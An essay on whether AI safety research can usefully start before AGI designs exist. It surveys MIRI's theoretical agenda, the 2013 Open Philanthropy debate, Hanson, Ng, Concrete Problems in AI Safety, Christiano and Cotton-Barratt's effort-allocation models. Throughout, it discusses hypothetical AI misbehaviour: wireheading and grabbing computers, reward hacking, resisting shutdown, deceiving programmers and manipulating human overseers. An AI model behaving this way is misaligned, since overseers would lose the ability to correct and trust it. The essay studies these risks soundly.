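Alexander first argued that anyone who accepts the first three steps believes humanity's survival depends on solving this problem, so it would be strange for them to call even an investigation a waste. He pointed out that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as everyone in history had spent on AI risk. This is a good reply to people who think society has better uses for the money, but it doesn't answer Ord, who wanted to spend the same effort on recruiting people for the same cause.

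His main answer was that researchers had already found problems that would affect many kinds of AI, and he gave three examples. The first is wireheading. Some people with electrodes in certain parts of the brain have pressed a button to stimulate those areas thousands of times an hour and lost interest in almost everything else. An AI that learns by seeking a reward might similarly discover how to set its own reward to the highest possible number. It would then have a reason to seize more computers to store a bigger number.

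Pascal's Wager is the argument that people should believe in God even if God is very unlikely to exist, because the consequences of wrongly disbelieving are so enormous. It doesn't persuade most people. But if a computer simply multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, a huge enough threat, however implausible, could make it do anything.

The third example is an AI that carries out commands too literally. If someone orders it to bring about world peace, the fastest and most certain method may be to kill everyone. Alexander thought nobody could word an order carefully enough to prevent this. Designers would have to make the AI want to do what people meant.

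Wireheading affects systems that learn from rewards, and Pascal's Wager affects systems that make decisions by formal calculation. Alexander said he would be extraordinarily surprised if future AIs used neither method. He was right about learning from rewards, which companies now use to train the leading systems. All three examples seem much less tied to one kind of machine than the advice about punch cards. However, they show only that people could recognise some problems early. Alexander said there were "even a couple of answers now", but at a much lower technical level than the big questions.

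Alexander compared the situation with faster-than-light travel. Nobody can build a ship that reaches even half the speed of light, but physicists already know that relativity will be the main obstacle. If people needed a faster-than-light ship by 2120 but could not approach the speed of light until 2100, they would be glad not to spend half of the remaining twenty years discovering relativity. He also argued against leaving the whole problem to later researchers, chiefly because they might have very little time and their experience with weaker systems might mislead them.

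### Exploratory engineering

In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) called this kind of early research "exploratory engineering" and described its history. They wrote that AI safety engineering consisted mostly of testing and of formal methods, which use mathematics to check a system's behaviour. Both are powerful, but engineers can apply them only to a particular system that already exists. They wanted to add a third approach, which predicts how broad classes of future AIs will behave from their mathematical structure.

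The term "exploratory engineering" comes from Eric Drexler, who used it for studying what the laws of physics allow people to build, regardless of the tools they have now. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that known physics would allow someone to write all 24 volumes of an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. Scientists worked out a good deal about spaceflight before anyone had launched a spacecraft, and researchers have been designing algorithms for quantum computers since the 1980s, long before they could build the machines to run them.

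Muehlhauser and Hibbard also mention Turing, who described the powers and limits of mechanical computers in the 1930s, several years before anyone worked out how to build them. This example is a good reply to the joke about punch cards, because Turing's results still apply to every ordinary computer, while any security advice he gave in 1945 would probably have gone out of date with the hardware. Early theory seems more likely to last when it states what all machines of some very broad kind can or can't do than when it recommends precautions for a particular machine.

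To apply this method to AI, researchers need something to reason about. Muehlhauser and Hibbard used versions of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI works roughly as follows:

1. It considers every possible universe that a computer program could describe, and treats simpler ones as more likely.
2. It updates those likelihoods as it makes observations.
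3. It considers the consequences of every action it could take, and chooses the one with the highest expected reward.

No computer can run the original model, so Muehlhauser and Hibbard relied on versions that need only a finite amount of computation. Researchers had used these models to prove some results about safety. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take control of their own inputs to maximise their reward, a behaviour called wireheading. Daniel Dewey showed that such agents would change whatever parts of the world produced their rewards, so an agent that depended on people for reward would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism.

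Researchers also used the same models to find some solutions. In 2012 Hibbard showed that an agent could avoid wireheading under three conditions: it knows something about its environment in advance, it has a utility function (which gives each outcome a number for how good it is) and not just a reward signal, and its designers define that function in terms of the agent's model of the world. Dewey proposed agents that start without knowing what to value and learn it from evidence, which requires their designers to specify what counts as evidence.

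These results are well beyond punch cards, but the historical comparison makes them look stronger than they are. Feynman's conclusions followed from laws that every physical object obeys, whereas no law requires an AGI to resemble AIXI. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledged that they were stretching Drexler's definition, that some experts doubted AIXI would lead to human-level AI, and that their models might never produce useful designs. They defended the models as a way to find problems, citing Butler Lampson, who used theoretical models in 1973 to identify the "confinement problem" of stopping a program from leaking information. Later research in computer security addressed it. Lampson's example supports doing theory early, though he was writing when people already had computers to study.

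### Why MIRI chose its research problems

MIRI released its technical research agenda, by its researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, on 23 December 2014 and announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The later revision, retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), concedes to critics that most of the work of aligning a real smarter-than-human system is difficult or even impossible to start without working designs. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to find the part of that work that people could start before designs existed.

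They chose problems that met four conditions. Researchers had to be able to make progress on them immediately. The problems had to be ones that few other people were already working on, which ruled out methods for proving programs correct. The results had to help with safe AI in particular, not just AI in general. And the problems had to be ones that people couldn't safely leave for AI systems to solve later.

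The last condition is a reply to some of the people who thought the work could wait because AIs would eventually do much of it. Soares and Fallenstein expected that people could leave a lot of the research on computer vision and language processing to AIs, because most AIs would have reasons of their own to improve at these. But if an AI has an incentive to deceive its programmers, nobody should rely on it to design the methods for correcting it. People would have to understand that problem before they could hand over any of the work.

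They also argued that testing would never be enough, even with a real system. They described an experiment by Bird and Layzell, published in 2002, in which an automatic search process had to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The process turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. An AI more intelligent than its designers could find even stranger solutions.

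Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding of exactly what problem the AI should solve and exactly why a particular system will solve it. The explanation of why a system works has to wait until there is a system, but they thought work on describing the problem could begin at once. They used chess as an illustration. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a player examines the tree of all possible continuations and works backwards from the results. No computer can search the full tree, but programmers can use this ideal to understand what their shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to describe an ideal solution for general intelligence in the same way.

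The chess example shows how a good theory can help builders, but chess is an unusually favourable case. Shannon had exact rules and an exact definition of winning, and digital computers already existed when he wrote. Nobody had an equally precise description of the problem for an agent acting in the real world. Most of the agenda was meant to supply one, so researchers couldn't yet know whether a neat description existed.

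Soares and Fallenstein accepted that the work might turn out to be irrelevant, but thought making no preparations was much riskier. Their first version also compared waiting to a cognitive bias that comes from the fear of wasted effort, a remark they wisely left out of the revision. They compared early theory with doing nothing, which doesn't show that early theory is better than recruiting, Ord's alternative.

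### How much "any design" assumes

Soares and Fallenstein said that their research would help people understand problems faced by "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system". Much of the theory, though, describes an agent that maximises a utility function. Some of the problems arise in far more kinds of AI than others, as this comparison shows:

| Problem | What an AI must be like for the problem to arise |
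|---|---|
| Following commands too literally | It pursues goals that people have specified imperfectly |
| Resisting shutdown | It plans ahead and prefers some outcomes to others |
| Wireheading | It seeks a reward that it is able to tamper with |
| Pascal's Wager | It lets enormous values outweigh tiny probabilities |
| The Löbian obstacle | It uses formal proofs to check successors that reason as it does |

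A large neural network could easily have the problems at the top of the table, whether or not it maximises anything. The Löbian obstacle, which took up much of MIRI's effort in 2013, is far more specialised. Suppose an AI will build a more intelligent successor only if it can prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. If both use the same logic, the AI must prove that its own logic is sound. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove even its own consistency. So an AI that relied on such proofs could trust only successors with weaker logic than its own.

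At the October meeting, Yudkowsky said that the obstacle might never matter in a real AI, because builders might use an approach in which it didn't arise, or someone might find a very simple solution. He valued the problem because it was a precise question that other people could work on, and a way to start thinking about how an AI reasons about itself. Open Philanthropy's transcript shows that even Steinhardt had misunderstood this after hearing it several times. He had thought Yudkowsky meant that the obstacle was small, not that it might not be an obstacle at all. Yudkowsky said it would be "kind of sad but still plausible" if the work taught them nothing about self-reference.

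His defence of the Löbian obstacle is reasonable, but it is closer to the argument from serial depth than to the argument that any AGI will face the same problems. He treats the obstacle as an early step towards a theory that might look very different. His defence also resembles Muehlhauser's argument about recruitment.

Near the end of the meeting, Yudkowsky suggested another problem, which was to design an agent that can rewrite itself but has no incentive to remove its shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed a program that stops whenever it reads a 1 from a particular input. Yudkowsky said this missed the point because stopping was a property of the machine running the mind, and the mind would build another machine without that property as soon as it could. He wanted a rational agent that wouldn't interfere when someone tried to press the button.

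Steinhardt said the words "rational agent" worried him because they assumed a lot about what an AI would be like. Yudkowsky replied that the assumptions were very mainstream. Steinhardt thought that the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks whatever has the highest expected utility, was a bad framework for AI, partly because no real system can do this. Yudkowsky invited him to choose another framework and show that an agent within it would leave the button alone.

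Generality is hard to keep when theorists move from describing a problem to proving a solution. They can describe the shutdown problem in ordinary language with very few assumptions about the AI. To prove that a solution works, they need an exact model of the agent, and the proof covers only agents that fit the model. Hibbard's solution to wireheading, for example, requires designers to define a utility function in terms of the agent's model of the world. Designers who train a system on data and can't read its model of the world may be unable to do this. The early theorists could be right that nearly every AGI would have a given problem and still produce solutions that worked for very few.

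Yudkowsky thought an AI could begin as "a big soup of heuristics", or rough rules of thumb, and later turn itself into an agent with something like a utility function. If advanced AIs tend to do this, a theory of such agents will eventually apply to them, whatever their original design. Steinhardt and Amodei both said they disagreed, and in 2013 nobody had a system to test the idea on.

MIRI didn't rely entirely on this possibility. In 2016 it produced a second agenda, for advanced systems built with machine learning. Taylor and colleagues (2016) set out eight research areas, all about giving an AI the right goals or limiting the harm if its goals are slightly wrong. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda had covered both subjects, but its longest part was about designing highly reliable agents, including the work on decision theory and the Löbian obstacle. The new agenda was not organised around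 designing such agents.

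## The case that useful safety work needs the actual systems

At the October 2013 meeting, Karnofsky agreed with Yudkowsky that people would have to solve the philosophical problems of giving an AI good goals, but he found it "kind of weird" to try to solve them in 2013. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he said the work belonged in "the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI" rather than in a laboratory of pure theory.

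Karnofsky doubted that people would ever be in a position to give an AI a utility function and tell it to maximise that function in the world. The others in the discussion seemed to assume that someone would one day do this, and were arguing about how to get the function right. Karnofsky expected that if people ever did reach that position, they would already have had many chances to test AIs in ways that were impossible in 2013.

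### Better experiments and better tools

Karnofsky thought that people would learn things from testing real AIs that they couldn't learn from theory, and that better AI would itself be a tool for solving the problems. If he was right about testing, safety researchers should start experimenting as soon as any relevant system exists, but if he was right about tools, they have a reason to keep waiting, because the tools will keep improving.

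The meeting itself raised a question that needed an experiment. Participants argued at length about whether an AI that had learned to predict people would have a concept of what they really want. Steinhardt thought it would, because people's actual desires would be one of perhaps a thousand concepts the AI used to predict them, even if it gave that concept no special importance. Yudkowsky thought the AI's natural concept would be whatever makes people agree, including all the ways of fooling them. Both claims were about what learning systems do, but neither man had a system he could examine to test them.

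Karnofsky had in mind a tool like Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. He told Yudkowsky that such a tool might make the safety problem orders of magnitude easier and still leave it almost impossibly hard. Without the tool, he put the odds of success at basically zero. He wanted to wait because he was pessimistic about theory, and he suspected he saw the problem as harder than Yudkowsky did.

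According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, Yudkowsky answered that AI might develop too fast for anyone to use the better tools. He also thought it unclear whether an AI could be extremely helpful with these problems and still be safe.

Some people at MIRI had more faith in such tools. In an online discussion before *Superintelligence* came out, one of its research fellows argued that if 10 to 50 people could make AI safe in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs that were not much more capable than people, but ran 1,200 times as fast, should be able to do it in less than a month. In that month, the AIs would do about twenty times as much work as the people would in 50 years. Each AI could also do 50 years of thinking in about two weeks, which answers much of the argument from serial depth, at least for steps that need only thought.

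Wei Dai replied that such AIs would probably be better at technical problems than philosophical ones, and might therefore speed up AI capabilities more than safety. He also pointed out that people could check very little of the work if the AIs did it all in a month.

### Whether testing could be enough

Steinhardt thought MIRI relied too heavily on proof. He believed statistical methods could be very robust without strong assumptions, and logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. He cited the brain, which usually keeps working after losing a part because hardly any of its decisions come from a single source.

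Muehlhauser compared building a safe AI with sending a rover to Mars. Engineers prove that some parts of the rover will work, test other parts statistically and add spare hardware. Steinhardt thought the comparison broke down because the rover's designers could rely on a very simple environment. Space is "really nice", he said, because it doesn't have much in it. Amodei then asked whether people should respond to AI's much greater complexity by trying harder to get proofs or by moving away from proofs and thinking in more statistical terms.

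Yudkowsky wanted something like proof only for the part of a safe AI that rewrites its own code, because errors there accumulate. If each rewrite has a one in a thousand chance of permanently corrupting the AI's goals, an AI that rewrites itself 1,000 times has only a 37% chance of keeping them. He thought formal logic was a bad fit for the outside world, and expected a safe AI to reason about the world with probabilities.

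Yudkowsky's other objection was that good test results may not carry over to a new context. If 1,000 items from a well-mixed barrel all work, he accepted that the next one has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. But he argued that the same reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that behaves well 10,000 times in a simulation and is then run in the real world for the first time, because the conditions have changed. An AI that becomes far more intelligent than people will also meet conditions that nobody could have included in the tests. His example was the smile-maximising AI.

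Steinhardt asked why this change was fundamentally different from the smaller changes that any working AI has to cope with. Yudkowsky granted that on a deep enough level the problems were similar, "which is why there's any hope whatsoever". If the problems are similar, researchers can deliberately change the context of a weak system, see what breaks, and learn something about stronger ones. Yudkowsky's argument gives them good reason not to treat a record of good behaviour as proof of safety, but little reason to avoid experiments.

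Amodei also suggested that an AI that had grown up in a virtual world might have basic misconceptions about the real one. If most potentially dangerous AIs had faults like this, they would fail before they could do serious harm, so safety and competence might be correlated. Yudkowsky replied that although an AI has to work in order to be safe, it can work without being safe.

### Feedback from people

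Amodei listed three ways to give an AI goals close to human values. Its builders could write a correct rule for working out what it should value, which was MIRI's approach. They could develop the design gradually, so that it never moved far from human values. Or they could build an AI that kept explaining its output and asking people whether the steps made sense, so that human feedback would anchor its goals.

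Yudkowsky said that people who hoped to avoid the basic philosophical problems by keeping humans involved were "doomed", because the AI would manipulate them. Steinhardt agreed that human supervision was not yet a concrete plan. Amodei suggested limiting the number of feedback rounds before people changed the design, and storing as little as possible of the AI's internal state between rounds. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help much, since whatever made the AI manipulate people the first time would make it do so again after a restart.

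Yudkowsky gave an example of how feedback might fail. People ask an AI for the code to run a facility that will produce a cure for malaria. The code contains a second, smaller AI, labeled something like "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The explanation is too hard to follow, so they run the code without understanding it. Amodei thought people could catch this by asking the AI what it expected to happen with and without the extra component. Yudkowsky answered that this would fail if somebody had stopped the AI from looking more than a year ahead, thinking that would make it safer.

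Amodei concluded that the "linchpin" of their disagreement was how hard it would be to see what an AI was doing internally. Yudkowsky had already said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because this kind of transparency was easier than he thought. He expected developers to get their systems working first and make them understandable later, if at all. Steinhardt thought the two went together, since people have to understand a program to debug it. This is a strong point for Karnofsky, because the disagreement depended so much on a question that could be answered only by studying real systems.

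Steinhardt also expected developers to work on goals for commercial reasons. As people wanted AIs to do more complicated things, developers would need ways to specify goals without writing them out by hand. Some programs could already infer from an expert's driving what the driver valued, such as smooth roads over slippery ones. Yudkowsky hadn't heard of this method. He pointed out that the programmers had supplied the categories of road in advance, and said he would be very impressed by a program that learned the concept of slipperiness on its own. But he also said if he believed in a gradual commercial path to an AI that understood human values, he would leave that part of the problem to companies.

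One story from the meeting shows that people can sometimes predict a failure. While helping Bostrom with a chapter on machine ethics, Yudkowsky suggested that a bank might use something like a neural network to approve loans. Even if the bank forbade the program to look at race, the program might still reject black applicants based on other facts that correlate with race. He said that something very like this later happened. But his prediction was about a familiar kind of machine. Banks and neural networks already existed, and he knew roughly how such a program would learn.

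### Hanson's case for waiting for concrete designs

The economist Robin Hanson made a general argument for delay in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). He asked why people shouldn't mostly wait and deal with problems later, given how little anyone understood about the architectures and motivations of future AIs.

Hanson compared AIs with organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful and, in his view, smarter than individuals, yet they have stayed largely under control. Their owners have good reasons to manage them well. Everyone else relies on law, competition, social norms and politics, and doesn't need to know how a particular firm works inside. He expected the same methods to keep working when organisations consisted partly of AIs.

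Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, saw little value in planning how to control AIs long before anyone could see in detail how they did tasks where a loss of control would matter. He argued that such details had usually been the key to controlling past systems. He expected that a taxi company would soon notice and replace a scheduling AI that stopped sending cars to the right places. An AI that took over a firm or an army would be more serious, but he thought people already had a lot of experience in preventing coups.

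Hanson also argued that money invested now can pay for far more analysis later. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 becomes $1.63 after 10 years, $4.32 after 30 and about $131 after 100. This makes the argument much stronger if AGI is a century away than if it is a decade away. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several, an estimate that now looks far too long.

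Hanson also opposed Ord's preferred alternative, building up the field. He asked the interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 being told to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. It would have been crazy for them to found a field of nuclear safety, he said, because people should build a field only just before they need it. The rule is sensible, but it supports his conclusion only if his dates are right. If a field takes 20 years to build and AGI is 25 to 35 years away, as Ord thought in 2014, people should start within 5 to 15 years. Starting at once would be 5 to 15 years early, compared with roughly a thousand in Hanson's example.

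The comparison with the year 1000 is also unfair because people then knew nothing about atoms or computers. By 2013, researchers had working neural networks and programs that learned from rewards, even if they didn't know which of these would lead to AGI.

Hanson's claim about past systems is harder to dismiss. Turing and Feynman, the theorists' favourite examples, worked out what machines could do, not how to control them. Lampson did study control, but he already had computers. However, Hanson's claim is about what has usually happened, and he gave no count of cases. He also made an exception for a hard takeoff, in which people might have no chance to act once the system existed.

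Hanson also worried that too many early warnings would teach the public to treat concern about AI as fearmongering and to take it less seriously when the danger was close. But he didn't object to small groups with small budgets exploring unlikely scenarios. The field was still tiny in 2014, so it may not have been spending too much even by his standards.

### "Overpopulation on Mars"

Many AI researchers had a simpler reason for thinking it was too early for safety work. In February 2015 Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He thought overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, if people had colonised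 the planet, but that it wasn't productive to work on it yet.

Ng thought human-level AI would need algorithms very different from existing ones. Translation programs had been trained on far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they were still much worse than human translators. He was more worried about machines taking people's jobs. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng made the Mars comparison again at a conference in March 2016.

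Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Ng by name in an October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that when to start on a problem should depend on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid that was going to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought that Ng had chosen the wrong comparison, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while people are putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. A closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

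The asteroid analogy is a good answer to the claim that AGI is too far away to matter, but a weaker answer to Ng's other point, that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's path and start designing something to deflect it, while in 2015 nobody could measure anything about an AGI.

Nuclear physics is a better comparison. Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Dafoe and Russell point out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed only a few years later. So Szilard had good reason to worry before any design existed. But engineers still needed to know how a reactor worked before they could make one safe, as Hanson would have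 expected.

Russell answered Ng more directly in his 2016 talk *AI: The Story So Far* by describing some of the work that people could do. Some of it addressed the problem Yudkowsky had put to Steinhardt of how to stop an AI from interfering with its own off switch. Russell proposed building an AI that is unsure what people want and tries to find out by observing them. If someone reaches for the switch, the AI has evidence that being turned off would serve their real goals better, so it has a reason to let them. The method for learning goals from behaviour was the one Steinhardt had described to Yudkowsky in 2013. Russell also thought companies would have strong economic reasons to develop the technique, because much simpler machines working around people would need to learn human values too.

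### Existing systems as a stand-in for AGI

If useful safety work needs a real system, researchers can either wait for AGI or study something similar enough in the meantime. By 2016 machine learning was improving fast, and some of the people who had doubted MIRI's theoretical approach proposed studying it. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and others, set out five practical research problems. Amodei was by then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups.

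The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from the poor design of real AI systems. It uses a household cleaning robot as its example. The table below lists the five problems and how the robot might go wrong in each case.

| Problem | Source of the problem | What a cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding side effects | The objective is wrong | Knock over a vase because it is in the way |
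| Avoiding reward hacking | The objective is wrong | Hide dirt, if it earns its reward whenever no dirt is visible |
| Scalable supervision | The right objective is too expensive to check often | Throw away something valuable because nobody can inspect every item |
| Safe exploration | Learning leads to bad behaviour | Put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out faster methods |
| Distributional shift | Learning leads to bad behaviour | Use methods in a home that were safe only in an empty factory |

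Two of these problems closely resemble ones Yudkowsky had been describing. Distributional shift, in which a system faces conditions unlike those it was trained in, is what he called a change of context. Reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its reward, is closely related to wireheading and to the AI that makes smiles. Steinhardt and Amodei may still have doubted that a highly capable AI would have such a crude goal, but they now considered simpler versions of the failure worth studying. The big difference from MIRI's work was that a researcher could train a small program, watch it exploit a loophole, and try to stop it.

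The robot was hypothetical, though, so even the concrete problems were partly imagined at first. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of them with real-world cases and argues that such frameworks don't adequately address some aspects of what goes wrong. Real accidents also depend on things a list of technical faults is likely to miss, such as who deploys a system and what they tell its users.

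In November 2016 Christiano gave a fuller argument for working on existing methods. He asked people to consider "prosaic" AGI, which developers would build without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. They would take methods much like those of 2016, add a great deal of computing power, and adjust the details until the system worked. The most likely method was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

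Christiano thought this would be dangerous because nobody knew how to make reinforcement learning carry out human wishes. Developers could train a system to increase a number, such as a company's profit, but not to do what the shareholders really wanted. A company run by such an AI might make better and cheaper products than its rivals, and might also manipulate people and influence governments. Its owners could limit what it was allowed to do, but anyone who removed the limits would gain an advantage.

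Most of Christiano's argument is about why researchers didn't need to wait. People working on prosaic AGI would learn which network design was best and how to train it, but the proposals for aligning it hardly depended on such details. He also gave a limit to how much researchers could gain by waiting to learn them:

Greatest speed-up from waiting = 1 ÷ (probability of the most likely possibility)

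Suppose there are three possible designs, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each needs a completely different approach to safety. Someone who works on the first design now has a 50% chance of doing useful work. An hour of that work is worth, on average, half as much as an hour by someone who already knows which design will be built, so waiting can at most double its value. A reader objected that a group would spread its effort across several designs. Christiano replied that he meant the first extra unit of effort, which should go to the most likely design. He agreed that an unlucky researcher could lose much more than the average.

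This formula helps test Ord's guess that early research has less than a tenth of the value of late research. For uncertainty about the design to cause a loss this large by itself, no design could have more than a 10% chance of being right, and work on one design would have to be useless for all the others. Neither condition seems likely for the details of a neural network. But the formula doesn't cover the other kinds of waste that worried Ord.

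It also leaves out the chance that AGI would not be prosaic. In 2016 Christiano said only that the chance of prosaic AGI was more than 10%. If the true figure was just over 10% and the work was useless in every other case, the estimate would return to Ord's one tenth. Christiano had two reasons for expecting better. The first was that other kinds of AGI would probably use many of the same techniques, so the work would be partly relevant to them. The second was that prosaic AGI was more likely than other kinds to arrive soon, when fewer people would be working on safety and each hour of work would matter more.

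Christiano thought that trying to align prosaic AGI could be useful even if it failed. Some people at MIRI believed that nobody could align it, and that builders needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution. If this one had none, people needed to know, because they would then have to agree not to build such systems. If it was easy, they could solve it quickly and move on. His reasoning is good as long as attempts at the problem give clear results, but researchers who failed for ten years might still not know whether the problem was impossible or they had missed something.

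Christiano's argument counts against Karnofsky's as well as MIRI's. He thought that having the AGI in front of them might make researchers several times more efficient, but wouldn't show them what to do if they had no idea how to proceed. They would need some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. He therefore thought researchers should begin with a concrete kind of system, and that they could do a lot of the thinking before anyone had built it. Companies now build their leading systems in much this way, so he chose a far better stand-in than AIXI.

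### From studying real systems to building the leading ones

AI companies later used the same reasoning to justify building the most capable models. In 2023, Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* said that a major reason the company exists is the need to do safety research on the most advanced ("frontier") systems. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* calls this the capability-enabled safety hypothesis and cites a related argument that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same year.

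*The Checklist*, a 2024 essay from inside Anthropic, treats access to frontier technology as a condition for much of the company's safety work. On this view, the threats to that work include a shortage of computing power, a failed training run and a missed breakthrough in AI methods, all of which would also worry any company trying to win the AI race.

Anthropic has also given a different reason for working at the frontier. It calls its position a "calculated bet" in a passage that Hacker News user kouteiheika quoted in December 2025. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have developers who care about safety at the frontier than leave it to others. This reason could hold even if safety researchers learned nothing from the largest models. Kouteiheika was unimpressed and asked what was safe about helping the American military. The user thought the real risk was that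 rich and powerful people would keep the technology for themselves.

Karnofsky wanted researchers to have an AI they could test, but that doesn't by itself require anyone to build a leading model. Researchers at a university can study reward hacking in a small program, for example. To justify building leading models, a company has to show that some important problems appear only in those models, and that its researchers couldn't study them through access to another company's models. The first claim is plausible, since Yudkowsky's worry was about behaviour that appears only when a system becomes more powerful. The second depends on whether other companies would give outsiders access.

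The main objection is that a company can bring the danger closer by building better models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* also describes the opposing view, that progress in capabilities doesn't bring progress in safety, and is therefore bad for the world unless safety advances at the same time. This objection was already being raised by the October 2013 meeting, where Amodei said he had several times heard Yudkowsky suggest that even efforts to make science more honest might be harmful, because they could speed up AI more than Friendly AI and leave less time for safety. Yudkowsky answered that it was harder to make that case about scientific debate in particular, but that he had lately felt ambivalent about news of academic growth.

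If a company that cares about safety brings AGI closer by joining the race, access to its models has to make safety researchers productive enough to make up for the lost time. Suppose AGI is ten years away and the company brings it one year closer. If all safety researchers can use the models, they have to become 11% more productive to get as much done in nine years as they would have in ten. If only a fifth have access, that fifth has to become 56% more productive. If the company brings AGI five years closer, researchers have to become twice as productive, even if all of them have access. Higher productivity won't help with steps that simply take time.

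If other companies would have built equally capable models just as soon, the new company does not reduce the time researchers have, and anything they learn from its models is a benefit. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on its assumption that powerful AI is coming regardless. Companies in the race will find that assumption hard to check, since each one that joins because of it gives the others a reason to go faster.

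## How much effort to aim at an early arrival of AGI

Safety researchers couldn't know how many years they had before AGI arrived. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked how much of the field's effort should go into preparing for an early arrival. This FHI technical report partly responded to Ord, whose advice to first set the field's direction and help it grow works best when there is plenty of time.

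### What only people working now can do

Cotton-Barratt accepted most of Ord's reasoning, but thought that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive gave two reasons to do more object-level work immediately. The smaller reason was that some other catastrophe or unforeseen event might ruin long-term preparations before they became useful. The larger was that hardly anyone except the people already working in 2015 could help if AGI arrived in 2025, whereas people who started work in the 2040s could still help if it arrived in 2060.

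If AGI arrives early, much less safety work will have been done beforehand. Suppose researchers will have done a combined 200 years of work if AGI arrives in 2025, and 5,000 years if it arrives in 2060. One more year of research adds 0.5% to the total in the early case and 0.02% in the late one. If research has diminishing returns, that extra year is worth far more in the early case, which may make up for the early case being less likely.

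The two cases also call for different work. If AGI is far off, it makes sense to encourage careers in AI safety, which may take decades to produce results. If it is close, Cotton-Barratt favoured object-level work, such as looking for ways to give an AI the right goals. He also thought researchers might then do well to make assumptions about what kind of AI would arrive, so that they would at least have solved some cases. Guessing the design may be the best option with only ten years left, though it looks rash if there are forty years to find out what it will be.

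Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would neglect the case where AGI arrives early unless they made a deliberate effort. If there is a 1% chance that AGI comes soon, then in most of the other 99% of cases, people will look back and think the chance was practically zero all along. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards. He acknowledged that people also like close, concrete problems, which could draw them to the early case, but he thought the fear of looking silly was probably stronger.

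### Logarithmic returns

To compare the two cases, Cotton-Barratt needed to know how fast returns diminish. He had worked out an answer for problems of unknown difficulty in an earlier essay for FHI, where he assumed that each problem takes some fixed amount of work to solve and that anything less achieves nothing. People can estimate that amount fairly well for a job like giving every child a laptop, but they don't know even its order of magnitude for proving the Goldbach conjecture or writing down a concrete description of human values. As a rough test, he counts a problem's difficulty as unknown if no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing the amount of work needed.

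For such problems, he suggested treating every doubling of difficulty within the plausible range as equally likely. If the lowest plausible difficulty is a and the highest is b, then after x units of work

Chance of success = ln(x/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

Chance that one more unit solves the problem = 1 ÷ (x × ln(b/a))

For example, suppose a problem might take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold increase in work adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. One more researcher-year adds about 0.11 points if people will otherwise do 100 years of work, but only 0.011 points if they will do 1,000. The value of an extra researcher-year is therefore inversely proportional to the total work people will do before they need the answer.

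The width of the plausible range, ln(b/a), matters much less. Even if one problem's difficulty spanned six orders of magnitude and another's spanned three, this term would differ only by a factor of two, so Cotton-Barratt left it out of his simpler models.

Cotton-Barratt found a similar pattern in whole fields of research. He imagined a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with people working on all the unsolved problems at once. Under logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work would be worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. In his spreadsheet it was worth about a quarter as much, which is reasonably close.

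### The direct value of work

Cotton-Barratt compared two cases. In the "soon" case (S), roughly human-level AGI arrives within 20 years of 2015. In the "later" case (L), it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. He ignored longer waits because work done in 2015 would then matter less. The 20-year boundary is somewhat arbitrary, and he said people could move it without changing the structure of the analysis.

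His first model counts only the direct value of an extra unit of work, v. This is the probability of facing the problem, p, multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it, m:

v(S) = p(S) × m(S)

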